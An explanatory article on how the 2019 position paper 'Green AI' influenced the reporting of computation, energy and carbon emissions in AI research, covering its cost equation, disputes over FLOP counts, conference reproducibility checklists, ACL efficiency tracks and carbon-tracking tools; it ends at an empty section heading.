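# How the paper "Green AI" influenced the reporting of compute and energy in AI research

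## What Green AI asked researchers to report

Training an AI model requires a lot of computation, which takes chips, electricity and money. Researchers have usually reported how accurate their models are but said much less about the computing resources needed to achieve that accuracy. *Green AI* (2019, revised 2020) is a position paper by Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni, written at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. It asks researchers to report the computation behind their results and to treat efficiency, alongside accuracy, as a measure of quality.

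By one estimate, the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Schwartz and colleagues used the name Red AI for research that gains accuracy mainly by using more computation, and Green AI for research that yields new results without increasing computation, and ideally while reducing it. They thought Red AI was valuable but far too dominant, because it emits carbon and shuts out researchers without large budgets. They wanted an undergraduate with a laptop to be able to write papers that the leading conferences would accept.

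Schwartz came to the subject mostly through the first concern and Dodge through the second, they explained in a podcast interview, Practical AI's *Green AI* (2021). When Dodge began a doctorate in 2013, he could train most of the models he needed on a used laptop in minutes or an hour. By 2019, many models no longer fitted on a single GPU, the graphics chip most researchers use to train them. Both men also recalled being surprised by another group's paper that came out shortly before theirs.

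In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the energy use and carbon emissions from training several well-known natural language processing (NLP) models. They sampled the chips' power draw in short runs, multiplied it by the full training times that developers had reported, and added 58% for cooling and other overheads. They then converted the electricity into carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) at the US average rate. Training Google's BERT model on GPUs emitted an estimated 1,438 pounds of CO2e, roughly as much as one passenger's flight across the United States. A neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate models to find a good design, emitted an estimated 626,155 pounds, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. The second estimate became famous, but it was calculated as if the search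 had run on GPUs. The search's developers had reported times for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, whose power draw was not public.

Strubell and colleagues also recommended that researchers report training time, computing resources and sensitivity to hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training). They wanted a standard, hardware-independent unit for this and suggested the number of arithmetic operations a model needs to finish learning. The call to report computation and a candidate unit were therefore both in print before Green AI. Later researchers usually cite the two papers together, so their citations rarely show which paper changed what researchers report.

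### The sample and the cost equation

To show how little attention efficiency received, Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from ACL (language processing), NeurIPS (machine learning) and CVPR (computer vision), and noted the main contribution claimed in each. Accuracy was the target in 90% of the ACL papers, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 75% of the CVPR papers. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers argued for a new efficiency result. The NeurIPS share was 55%, because many papers there prove how fast an algorithm improves with more examples or steps.

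The sample is small. If each conference supplied twenty papers, as the round percentages suggest, one paper changes a figure by five percentage points. The sample also records researchers' aims rather than what they disclosed, so it provides no baseline for reporting.

The paper's more lasting device is an equation for the cost of a result R:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

E is the amount of computation needed to process one example. It rises with the size of the model. BERT-large had about 350 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while Grover, the Allen Institute's own model, had 1.5 billion and took two weeks to train on 256 TPU chips. D is the size of the training set. BERT-large learned from 3 billion word-pieces, and XLNet, which outperformed it, learned from 32 billion. H is the number of hyperparameter experiments, or how many times the researchers train the model while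 developing it. In one architecture search, Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks.

Suppose a model needs 10^9 operations per example, the training set holds 10^6 examples, and the researchers make 50 trial runs. One run takes 10^15 operations, and the whole project takes 5 × 10^16. A paper that describes only the final run accounts for one fiftieth of the operations. "Green AI" acknowledges that the equation is a simplification. It leaves out repeated passes over the data and the effect of some hyperparameters on the number of operations per example.

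Reporting the compute for a single model can leave out most of what a project used. Strubell and colleagues checked the logs of one of their own language models and found 4,789 training jobs over 172 days. The jobs took 239,942 GPU-hours, about 2,000 times the 120 needed for a single model. At cloud prices, the single model would have cost $52 to $175 and the full project $103,000 to $350,000.

Because the three factors are multiplied together, an increase in one can cancel a reduction in another. Engineers had long worked on models efficient enough to run on phones or in self-driving cars, but most of that work reduces only E. A model that needs little compute to run may still have taken thousands of training runs to find.

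### Five measures of cost

Schwartz and colleagues wanted a measure that would stay the same across laboratories, at different times and on different hardware. They compared five.

Carbon emissions are the environmental concern, but they depend on the local power grid, so a laboratory could look efficient because of its location. *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints* (Henderson, Hu and colleagues, 2020) later estimated the size of this effect. A job in Estonia, which burned mainly oil shale, would emit about 30 times as much as the same job in hydroelectric Quebec. In California, a daytime run emitted roughly two thirds as much as a run at night because of solar power. Henderson and colleagues favoured reporting carbon, but they too ranked algorithms by energy instead.

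A position paper for ICML 2026, *Position: Carbon Footprint Reporting Should Be Routine*, recommends normalizing emissions to a reference grid, as if every laboratory drew on the same power supply. This removes differences due to place and time, but the normalized figure is electricity use multiplied by a constant. *Green AI* also rejected electricity use as a measure, because the same model draws different amounts on different chips.

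Running time has the same weakness, and it also varies with the number of processor cores and what else the machine is running. The number of parameters does not depend on hardware and is a good guide to memory use, but two models with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of computation. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has more parameters than the later ResNet but needs far less computation.

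"Green AI" asked researchers to report floating-point operations (FPO), the number of basic arithmetic steps a computation takes, which most other researchers call FLOPs. Researchers can calculate this number on paper by assigning a value to each addition and multiplication and adding these up. For example, multiplying a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix by a vector takes a million multiplications and 999,000 additions on any chip.

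*Green AI* said that few AI researchers had adopted FPO. But *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) called it the most common cost indicator in many papers, especially in computer vision, and cited examples from as early as 2015. A difference in what was counted may help explain the disagreement. Researchers typically reported FPO for one pass through a model, as Henderson and colleagues noted, while *Green AI* asked for a total that included training and every tuning run.

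"Green AI", however, uses the older count, FPO per image, in its own example. Moving from ResNet to its successor ResNeXt raised that count by almost 35% and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, by 0.5 points. This illustrates diminishing returns, but it covers only the E in the equation.

### The dispute over FPO

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged two limits of FPO from the start. It ignores memory use, which can add to energy use and financial cost, and it depends on the programming, since two implementations of the same model may do very different amounts of work. But they also wrote that FPO was tied to energy use and strongly correlated with running time, a claim that others later disputed.

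Henderson and colleagues tested how well the number of floating-point operations (FPO) predicts energy use and running time. They ran a single image 50,000 times through each of a range of trained image classifiers and measured the energy with their own carbon tracker, software that estimates the energy and emissions of a computation. Across different architectures, FPO explained about 8% of the variation in energy (R² = 0.083) and almost none of the variation in time (R² = 0.005). Within the VGG family, whose members use the same operations in different numbers, the fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.999 for energy and 0.998 for time). FPO predicts poorly across architectures partly because some operations leave a chip idle while data loads. In one network built around MobileNet, a design for phones, a single type of operation made up 3% of the arithmetic but took 83% of the training time.

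The 2020 version of "Green AI" lists this objection first among FPO's limits. It also says that FPO "often" correlates with running time, whereas the earlier version called the correlation "strong".

Dehghani and colleagues extended the criticism to any measure used on its own. They compared a standard Transformer, the usual design for language models, with two variants. The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters from layer to layer, so it looks efficient by parameter count but inefficient by FPO. The Switch Transformer has a great many parameters but uses only some of them for each input, so it looks efficient by FPO but inefficient by parameter count. A researcher can therefore make a model look better by choosing which measure to report. Reporting speed does not solve the problem, because speed depends on the hardware and the programmer's skill, as "Green AI" had already noted.

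In language processing, *The Framework Tax* (2023) raises a similar objection, citing Green AI as an example of relying on a proxy that often fails to predict real efficiency. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, found further evidence of this when they repeated an earlier experiment on a newer GPU. They varied the shape of convolutional layers, the building blocks of many image models, while holding FPO constant. As they enlarged the kernel (the small window that a layer slides across an image) and shrank the image to compensate, running time rose roughly with the square of the kernel size. In another test, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17–20% faster than layers with neighbouring channel counts. A correction formula from the original experiment mostly underestimated the running times.

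Barba Roque and Cruz measured time, not energy, on one GPU and one kind of layer. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026) compressed language models for programming tasks and found that FPO did not consistently track measured energy. They got better results when their software minimized predicted energy directly.

FPO has predicted energy use well in other recent tests, though. In *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2025) predicted the GPU energy of four image generators on three types of chip. They used FPO as the main term, adjusted for the chip, numerical precision and image resolution, and reached an R² above 0.9 within a given model and chip. The predicted ranking by energy use also largely held for models and chips they had left out of the fit.

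*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) recorded power and Model FLOPs Utilization (MFU) in almost 3,000 training runs on six GPUs. MFU is the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a job achieves. Power rose in a roughly straight line with MFU on every chip, with a typical error of about 10%, though each chip needed its own line.

Their measurements also help to explain why the other studies disagree. A job of F operations on a chip with a peak rate of P operations per second lasts F / (P × MFU) seconds, so

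Energy = Power × F / (P × MFU)

If a chip stays equally busy throughout, power and MFU are constant and energy is proportional to F. If the chip spends most of its time waiting for data, the same F takes far more energy. Enskat and Wiesner measured an MFU of 28–44% with batches of 128 examples. When they processed one example at a time, MFU fell below 1.3% but power fell only to about 60% of its earlier level, which implies that each operation took at least a dozen times as much energy. The classifiers that Henderson and colleagues ran on a single image probably also left the chip mostly waiting for data. Iyengar and colleagues generated one image at a time too, but image generators do so much arithmetic per byte of data that the chip stays busy.

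FPO is also practical because outsiders can estimate it for models that companies keep closed, using the length of the text and a guess at the model's size. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a paper on language models in education, recommends FPO as a consistent benchmark for this purpose but says the estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

FPO is therefore a good measure of how much arithmetic a method needs, and any laboratory can reproduce it. It is an unreliable proxy for energy use when designs differ, and researchers who report only FPO have not told readers how much energy they used.

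### The requests

Schwartz and colleagues called Green AI an option, not a mandate, although they suggested that papers "could be required" to plot accuracy against computation. They set no limit on how much computing researchers could do. In *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research*, Hershcovich, Bingler and colleagues (2022) worried that the word "green" would lead people to think efficiency was enough, even though efficient models still consume resources and cause emissions. They acknowledged that *Green AI* had never argued that efficiency was enough.

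The paper contains five requests, and none of them is for a carbon or electricity figure:

1. Report the total FPO behind a result, including all the hyperparameter tuning as well as the final training run.
2. Report the price of finding, training and running the model, so that other researchers have a baseline to improve on.
3. Report accuracy as a function of budget, and not only the best score. Dodge, Schwartz and Smith had helped to devise a method for this in "Show Your Work", another paper of 2019. A laboratory with little money can then compare its model with a rival's at a budget it can afford.
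4. Have reviewers at the major conferences give credit for efficiency, even where a paper sets no record for accuracy.
5. Release trained models, which saves others the cost of training them again. Organizations were already doing this, and the authors encouraged them to continue.

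## Conference records: checklists, efficiency tracks and workshops

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so a few organizers can affect thousands of papers by adding one question to a submission form. Because organizers also tend to record where their rules come from, their forms, calls for papers and committee documents are good evidence of who proposed a rule and whether Green AI influenced it.

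### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS introduced its reproducibility checklist shortly before *Green AI* appeared. Authors use the checklist to state which details of their experiments a paper includes. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, who describe it in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), proposed it in late 2018 and tested it in January 2019 on the final versions of the 2018 papers. NeurIPS made it compulsory for new submissions in May 2019, and Schwartz and colleagues posted *Green AI* that July.

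Pineau and colleagues wanted to make published results easier to reproduce, and they drew heavily on the journal *Nature*'s checklist for the life sciences. They discussed expensive experiments only as an obstacle to reproduction and did not mention emissions. Some researchers had objected to a policy of sharing code because hardly anyone could afford to repeat work like BERT or the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Pineau and colleagues replied that other groups had reproduced both within months.

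In 2020 the organizers of ICML (another large machine learning conference) and EMNLP (a large NLP conference) adapted the checklist for their own authors. AAAI, a general AI conference, began requiring a different checklist in 2021, as Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) noted in *Reproducibility in NLP*. The main computer vision conferences provided checklists but did not collect the answers.

### "Show Your Work"

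The NLP version of the checklist grew out of *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2019), which three of *Green AI*'s four authors helped to write. *Show Your Work* argued that a test score is hard to interpret unless readers know how much tuning went into it. A team that tries 100 hyperparameter settings will usually find a better one than a team that tries five, even if both use the same model.

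They proposed that researchers report the score they would expect to reach after 1, 2, 3 or more trials, and plot it as a curve. The scores are for validation data, the examples that researchers set aside for comparing versions of a model during development. Suppose a team picks its settings at random and records the score V of each trial. The expected best score after n trials is then

E[best of n] = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

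The sum runs over the scores v that the team observed, and P is the share of trials that scored at or below v (or strictly below it). The term in brackets is the probability that v is the best of n random draws.

If three trials scored 60, 70 and 80, for example, the expected score after one trial is their average, 70. For two trials, there are nine equally likely pairs of scores. The best score is 80 in five of them, 70 in three and 60 in one, so the expected best is 74.4. For three trials, it is 76.7. Researchers can calculate the curve from trials they have already run, so it requires no extra training. But the method requires random search, and many researchers tune by hand.

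The curves showed that which model scores higher can depend on the budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues ran 50 trials each of a neural network and of logistic regression, a much simpler method, on a test of sentiment in text. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than ten trials, and the neural network had the higher score for larger ones. Measuring the budget in trials also favors the network, because training it took 39 seconds on a GPU, while training logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor.

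In another case they re-examined earlier researchers' finding that it was better to leave ELMo, a pretrained language model, unchanged than to train it further on the task at hand. The new curves showed the same for budgets between about six hours and one day. With ten days, further training was better, and with less than six hours, it was better not to use ELMo.

The method can also give a rough estimate of a budget that a paper omits. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues estimated that random search would need 18 GPU-days to match the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model. BiDAF's developers had reported neither their budget nor how they tuned the model.

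*Show Your Work* ends with a ten-item checklist and compares 50 experimental papers from EMNLP 2018 against it. None reported every item. Only 18% described the computing infrastructure, 14% gave a running time and 10% gave the number of hyperparameter trials.

*Show Your Work* cites *Green AI* for the widening gap between the largest computing budgets and everyone else's. But it credits Pineau's checklist as the basis of its own. Eight of the ten items in the *Show Your Work* checklist came from Pineau's, including those on infrastructure and running time. One of the two additions was the number of trials, which is the H in *Green AI*'s cost equation.

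### The NLP Reproducibility Checklist

EMNLP made this list a compulsory part of its submission form in 2020, and three more NLP conferences used versions of it in 2021. Magnusson and colleagues traced the origins of the list's 19 items. Eleven match items on the machine learning checklist, and four combine or split items from it. The remaining four cover validation scores, the number of hyperparameter trials, the number of parameters and the languages in the data.

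NLP authors would therefore probably have faced questions about infrastructure and running time even without *Green AI*. That is less clear for the question about trials, because Dodge, Schwartz and Smith had argued for it in both of their 2019 papers.

Authors had to complete the form but did not have to report anything. They could answer "no" to an item and still submit. Reviewers saw the answers, but the conferences did not publish them.

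Conference organizers changed the wording of the checklist item. EMNLP 2020 and ACL 2021 asked for the average running time of each approach. NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* and EMNLP 2021 accepted an "estimated energy cost" as an alternative. Authors could satisfy the item without measuring energy by reporting the running time, which most would already have had in their logs.

Conference checklists did not keep the curve from *Show Your Work* as a separate item. EMNLP 2020 and ACL 2021 asked for expected validation performance or a similar measure that accounted for the number of trials. NAACL 2021 and EMNLP 2021 asked only for summary statistics such as a mean or error bars.

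### What the forms ask now

Most large NLP conferences now share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review (ARR), run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly body. Authors who submit papers to ARR complete a "Responsible NLP Research" checklist. In question C1, they state whether they reported the number of parameters, the total computational budget (in GPU-hours, for example) and the computing infrastructure. In its guidance, ARR tells authors to count all their experiments, "not just the final runs", and to estimate if they have no exact figure.

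This is close to *Green AI*'s first request, which was to report the total computation behind a result, including all the tuning. ARR does not cite *Green AI*, but says it based its checklist largely on three others: the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, a checklist on responsible data use, and the NLP Reproducibility Checklist built from *Show Your Work*. The programme chairs of NAACL 2022 developed the new form with ARR's editors and Jesse Dodge, who had co-written both *Green AI* and *Show Your Work* in 2019. The checklist's connection to *Green AI* is therefore through the people who worked on it, especially Dodge.

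NeurIPS (2021) introduced a new checklist that built on the societal impact statements it had required the year before. In the 2026 guidelines, the eighth of 16 questions concerns computing resources. Authors should state the type of hardware, the memory and the running time, give the compute for each run, and estimate the total. They should also disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the paper reports, for example in failed experiments.

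| Form | Computation | Energy or emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020, ACL 2021 | Infrastructure, running time, parameters, number of hyperparameter trials | Not requested |
| NAACL 2021, EMNLP 2021 | Infrastructure, running time, parameters, number of training and evaluation runs | Energy cost accepted in place of running time |
| ARR, current | Infrastructure, parameters, total budget for all experiments | Environmental impact given as one example of a risk to discuss |
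| NeurIPS 2026 | Hardware, memory, running time, compute per run, estimated total, any unreported compute | Not requested in the checklist |

None of these forms includes a question about FPO, the measure that Schwartz and colleagues preferred. Three of the four include one about the number of parameters, which Schwartz and colleagues had judged a poor guide to computation. GPU-hours are easier to collect than FPO because researchers can read them off a log or a bill, but a new chip does far more arithmetic in an hour than an old one. A reader who knows both the chip and the hours can still roughly estimate the energy used, much as Strubell and colleagues did in 2019.

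Neither ARR nor NeurIPS currently requires a figure for energy or emissions. The code of ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook tells researchers to consider whether their work will produce "substantial amounts of greenhouse gasses", but it does not tell them to measure those emissions. The question on limitations in the NeurIPS paper template tells authors to discuss the computational efficiency of their algorithms.

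Organizers could ask researchers to report the emissions from their experiments. NeuCLIR, a shared task in which teams build systems for searching across languages, recommends that participants run CodeCarbon, a carbon tracker. Participants add a few lines to their program, and the tracker saves its estimates to a file. The organizers suggest an online calculator for anyone who cannot get it to work. But NeuCLIR's participants are a small group of volunteers, and a conference like NeurIPS, which received 6,743 submissions in 2019, would have to ask far more people.

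ARR and NeurIPS are both stricter about completing the checklist than about reporting compute. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack a checklist, and ARR does the same if authors systematically leave out the required section numbers or justifications. Both let authors answer "no" to the compute question if they explain why, and a "no" is not normally a reason for rejection.

### The ACL working group

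*Green AI* was more directly connected to the efficiency tracks, which are conference subject areas with their own reviewers for work on using less computation or data. In 2021, EACL, the ACL's European conference, introduced a "Green and Sustainable NLP" track chaired by Roy Schwartz, a co-author of *Green AI*, and Emma Strubell. In their introduction, they said they wanted to promote efficiency "as a core evaluation criterion for NLP models alongside accuracy", which is almost exactly what *Green AI* had proposed.

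They invited work on efficient methods, better reporting of how results change with the available computation, and new ways to measure efficiency. They took a less definite position than *Green AI* on how to measure efficiency, listing running time, parameters, FPO and dollar cost and saying it was often unclear which to use.

The attempt to make such changes permanent began with a chance conversation between Schwartz and Iryna Gurevych, then a member of the ACL's Executive Committee. Gurevych had come to give a talk at Schwartz's laboratory and suggested working through the ACL. Schwartz brought in Strubell, Dodge and Andreas Rücklé, and they met weekly to draft a policy. They also assembled an advisory panel that included people who disagreed with them. Schwartz described these events in June 2022 at a seminar that Schwartz, Gurevych, Dodge and Strubell had organized at Schloss Dagstuhl,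 a German centre for computer science. The notes appear in the seminar report by Dodge, Gurevych and colleagues, *Efficient and Equitable Natural Language Processing in the Age of Deep Learning*.

The Executive Committee appointed a working group, which asked ACL members for comments on its report in November 2021. In *Efficient NLP policy document*, Arase, Blunsom and colleagues (2021) gave two reasons for acting: the growth in computation excluded much of the community from work on the best models, and it used increasing amounts of energy. *Green AI* raises the same two concerns, and three of its four authors were among the group's twelve members.

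According to Schwartz, the group made three recommendations:

1. Add instructions on efficiency for authors and reviewers, and a question to the review form.
2. Hold an efficiency track at all future conferences.
3. Use badges to encourage authors to submit code and data.

Schwartz acknowledged that the group's proposals had little force. The Executive Committee could adopt them, but each conference's programme chairs could still ignore them. The group hoped to get its text into the ACL's conference handbook and expected to have to persuade some chairs individually. Anna Rogers, an NLP researcher, pointed out that the chairs also change every year, so only changes that people like tend to last. Another participant, Alexander Koller, thought changes made through ARR would be more likely to last because the Executive Committee controls it.

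### What ACL members wanted

The working group had also surveyed the ACL's members over 17 days in July 2021. Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) analysed the 312 responses in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*. In the previous year, 57% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment that mattered to one of their projects because they lacked computation. About 62% had access to fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people had access to 86% of all the GPUs reported.

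An efficiency track was the most popular proposal, and 89.8% of respondents said they would consider submitting to one if they had suitable work. That condition makes the support look stronger than it is. Reviewers should have to justify requests for additional experiments, according to 83.7% of respondents. Almost a third had received a request they lacked the resources to meet, and most of them thought it was unjustified.

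Members were less keen on new duties for authors. When asked whether authors should have to justify how they spent their computing budget, 41% said yes and 36% were unsure. This suggests that many members saw the problem more as unfair reviewing than as missing information. It does not show that they opposed disclosure, because justifying a budget is more work than reporting it.

The sample was not representative. The group advertised the survey by email and on Twitter, which probably attracted people who already cared about the subject, and nobody in Africa responded. Some respondents doubted that the ACL was the right body to deal with climate change.

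### From policy to practice

EMNLP introduced an efficiency track in 2022. Lee and colleagues say it followed from the survey, though several of them had served in the working group and were describing the effects of their own work. NAACL 2022 had already begun awarding badges, with 175 for code, 98 for trained models and 20 for reproducible results.

Reviewing changed more slowly. In 2023, Lee and colleagues were still suggesting that ARR tell reviewers to consider a paper's computing budget before asking for more experiments.

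The track has lasted in another form, without the word "green" in its name. In 2026, the call for papers from ACL Rolling Review (ARR) listed "Efficient Methods for NLP" as one of 30 standing subject areas, and the area no longer depends on each year's chairs. Authors in any area could also mark their paper as a contribution to efficiency or to work with little computing power. ARR does not say where the efficiency area came from, but it closely matches the working group's second recommendation.

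A separate area helps people who work on efficiency find sympathetic reviewers. It does much less to affect how reviewers elsewhere judge papers that set records using enormous amounts of compute, which is what Schwartz and colleagues most wanted to change. The Dagstuhl participants had a similar argument. Jonathan Frankle, a machine learning researcher, asked why they did not form a new community, as fairness researchers had. Strubell replied that this would be "sort of like checking out" and preferred to change the existing one.

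Leon Derczynski, another NLP researcher, thought nobody could really measure the effect of many changes to reviewing. Koller answered that some results were easier to count, such as how many people release their code.

### SustaiNLP

Other researchers were also organizing around efficiency. SustaiNLP, a workshop on simple and efficient NLP, first met online in November 2020, five months before the EACL conference. In its founding description, the organizers criticized researchers for chasing higher scores on public leaderboards with ever more complex models, often without showing that the complexity was necessary. They wanted more efficient models, simpler designs and better reporting of experiments, and they ran a contest for models that use little energy once trained.

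In the proceedings, *SustaiNLP* (2020), the organizers say they received 48 submissions for the workshop's first edition and accepted 28. They also invited presentations of 38 related papers that EMNLP had accepted for its companion volume, *Findings*. One of the workshop's own papers examined how accurately software measures the energy use of NLP models.

None of the seven organizers had co-written *Green AI*, though one of them, Vered Shwartz, worked at the Allen Institute. Roy Schwartz, who has a similar surname and did co-write the paper, was one of several dozen reviewers on the programme committee. Strubell and Andrew McCallum, who co-wrote the other 2019 paper, had more prominent roles, Strubell as an invited speaker or panellist and McCallum as a member of the steering committee.

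*Green AI* may well have encouraged the SustaiNLP organizers, but they also had a closer example in machine translation, where researchers already held a contest for efficient systems. The organizers acknowledged that their own contest was similar. The workshop was still meeting in 2022, when the Dagstuhl participants discussed how to keep a community interested in efficiency. Schwartz named SustaiNLP when asked whether there had been any workshops or tutorials on the subject.

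## Measurements and counts: what research papers report

The main AI conferences ask authors about hardware and running time, but not about emissions. Researchers who want to report emissions have to estimate them, usually with a carbon tracker.

### How carbon trackers work

A carbon tracker multiplies four numbers:

Emissions = power × time × overhead × carbon intensity

Power is the rate at which the chips draw electricity, and time is how long they run. The overhead factor accounts for the electricity used for cooling and the data centre's other needs. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity.

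Suppose a researcher trains a model for 100 hours on eight chips that each draw 0.3 kW. The chips use 8 × 0.3 × 100 = 240 kWh, or 288 kWh with an overhead of 20%. On a grid that emits 0.4 kg of CO2e per kWh, the run emits about 115 kg. On a grid that emits 0.05 kg per kWh, it emits about 14 kg, although the method is equally efficient in both places.

A few papers now publish this calculation. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) measured 71 kWh for its largest set of experiments, multiplied this by Sweden's average of 36 g of CO2e per kWh, and reported 2.56 kg. At the Danish average of 143 g, which the paper used for a smaller experiment, the same electricity would have produced about 10 kg. The researchers left out their use of ChatGPT because they did not know its emissions.

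Hershcovich and colleagues described four tools for making such estimates. ML CO2 Impact (2019) is an online calculator. A researcher enters the type of chip, the hours, the cloud provider and the region, so it also works for experiments that have already finished. The other three are software packages that run alongside an experiment:

- Henderson and colleagues' experiment-impact-tracker (2020) estimates energy, computation and emissions and produces a standard "carbon impact statement".
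- Carbontracker (2020) also predicts what a full training run will emit, so a researcher can stop early if the figure is too high.
- CodeCarbon also suggests ways to reduce emissions, such as improving the code or moving the work to a region with more renewable power.

When Bannour and colleagues (2021) tried these tools and others on an NLP task, they got substantially different figures, because the tools are based on different assumptions. Readers therefore can't safely compare emissions from two papers that used different tools.

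Cloud computing makes it harder to know the carbon intensity of the electricity a job uses. Dodge and colleagues (2022) developed a way to measure it for rented machines and found that it varied significantly with the data centre's region and the time of day. Carbon emissions are still the right measure for deciding where and when to run a job, which is consistent with *Green AI*'s advice against using them to compare methods.

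A tracker also counts only the runs that a researcher tracks. *Green Recommender Systems* (2025) estimated that running the experiments for a typical paper on recommender systems once takes 151.2 kWh, but that the whole paper takes 40 times as much, 6,048 kWh, because of preliminary and repeated work. The factor of 40 is an informed guess based on interviews with software developers and practitioners.

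The trackers are weak evidence of *Green AI*'s influence because they automate the calculation that Strubell and colleagues did in 2019 and report a quantity that *Green AI* argued against using for comparisons. Hershcovich and colleagues thought that calling research "green" had raised some awareness of its environmental impact, but found that few NLP researchers had adopted the trackers.

### The SustaiNLP contest

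The organizers of the SustaiNLP workshop used experiment-impact-tracker to judge their 2020 contest for efficient language models. *Overview of the SustaiNLP 2020 Shared Task* (Wang and Wolf, 2020) cites both *Green AI* and Strubell and colleagues for the concern about environmental impact, but the organizers followed Henderson and colleagues in measuring energy instead of FPO.

Entrants submitted systems for seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a standard test of language understanding. The organizers ran every system three times on the same type of machine and averaged the results. Using the same hardware addressed *Green AI*'s main objection to measuring electricity, which was that the amount used depends on the hardware.

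The SustaiNLP 2020 contest counted only the energy used to answer the test questions, not the energy used in training. The organizers gave two reasons in the rules. Nearly all entrants would start from a model that someone else had trained, and it was unclear how much of the energy from that earlier training to attribute to each entrant. The organizers also expected models in commercial use to consume most of their lifetime energy after training.

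| System | Hardware | Energy (kWh) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | GPU | 0.329 | 64.5 |
| Most efficient entry | GPU | 0.015 | 63.8 |
| BERT-base | Ordinary processors | 1.449 | 64.5 |
| Most efficient entry | Ordinary processors | 0.066 | 63.6 |

The best GPU entry used less than a twentieth of BERT-base's energy and scored 0.7 points lower. Its developers trained a smaller model to imitate BERT, removed parts of the network, stored numbers at lower precision and processed many examples at once.

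The entry scored lower than BERT-base on six of the seven tasks, but its 7.2-point gain on COPA, a small test of cause and effect, makes the average loss look slightly smaller. Without COPA, the average gap is about two points, which still seems small for such a large saving.

All six entries came from one team, so the contest is better evidence of what was technically possible than of how many researchers wanted to compete on efficiency. The measurements were also noisy. Two of the entries used the same model for the largest task, but one consumed 41% more energy on it than the other. Wang and Wolf attributed such variation to differences in the computing environment. An error of that size could easily change the order of two good entries, though it hardly matters for a twentyfold saving.

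Of the terms in *Green AI*'s cost equation, the contest measured only E, the resources used to process one example. The winning methods required extra training, which the contest did not count against them.

### What authors said they reported

The conference checklists cover far more researchers than the contest did. Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four NLP conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared the responses for accepted papers with the 50 EMNLP 2018 papers that Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues had read for *Show Your Work*. Authors reported eight of the ten items more often than in 2018.

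Reporting then levelled off. For a typical item, the highest and lowest rates at the four conferences differed by only about two percentage points. Code sharing did not increase either.

Among submissions without shared code, only 29.8% reported every efficiency item, and 21.2% reported none. This is a serious gap because outsiders can hardly estimate how much compute or energy an experiment used if they have neither the code nor the figures.

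The increase since 2018 may be real, but the comparison can't show that the checklist caused it. The 2018 figures come from researchers who read other people's papers, while the 2020 and 2021 figures come from authors describing their own, which they tend to do generously. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of authors said they had provided code, but reviewers found it for only 27.7% of submissions. Some NLP authors answered "yes" to every item, and conferences accepted their papers less often than expected for papers with such full reporting. Magnusson and colleagues suspected that some of these authors had filled in the form inaccurately.

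There is also a bias in the other direction, because the 2018 sample contained only experimental papers, to which more of the items apply. Even a perfect count would not show what authors would have done without a checklist, since every submission in the later data came with one. Reporting might have been improving anyway.

### What readers found in the papers

A better comparison uses papers that researchers read themselves in both periods. Hershcovich and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2021 and counted borderline cases as reported. Of these papers, 28% gave the duration of training, 3% gave the location of the computers, and none gave energy use or emissions.

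In the 2018 sample from the same conference, 14% of papers gave a running time, so reporting of time may have doubled in three years. But both samples are small, and the two groups of readers used slightly different definitions. The result is also modest, given that the EMNLP 2021 submission form included a question for every author about running time or energy cost.

Many of the papers that did give such details gave them to help others reproduce the work, which was also the checklists' main purpose.

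Hershcovich and colleagues saw a risk that the "green" label might make efficiency seem sufficient. They compared this to greenwashing, in which a company advertises one favourable feature of a product and leaves out the rest.

Efficiency figures were also rare on public leaderboards. In *On the Opportunities of Green Computing*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2023) counted results on 20 well-known benchmarks up to October 2023. Their counts add up to 2,662 results for accuracy and 616 for efficiency, such as FPO, time or number of parameters. ImageNet accounted for 480 of the 616, and about half of its entries included an efficiency figure. The share was about 8% across the other 19 benchmarks, and ten of them had no efficiency figures, including all five for question answering.

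These counts cover only what a leaderboard listed, and the papers may have reported more. Computer vision researchers were already reporting FPO before 2019, so *Green AI* had little to do with that practice. Question answering researchers, whom Schwartz and colleagues were better placed to influence, had not started reporting it on the leaderboards.

More researchers began studying AI's environmental impact as a subject in itself, a specialty that took its name from *Green AI*. Verdecchia, Sallou and Cruz (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Green AI*, found 98 such studies up to mid-2022, 28 of which dealt with monitoring energy or carbon. The number of studies rose from seven in 2019 to 20 in 2020. This growth does not mean that other researchers report their own energy use.

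### Audits since 2025

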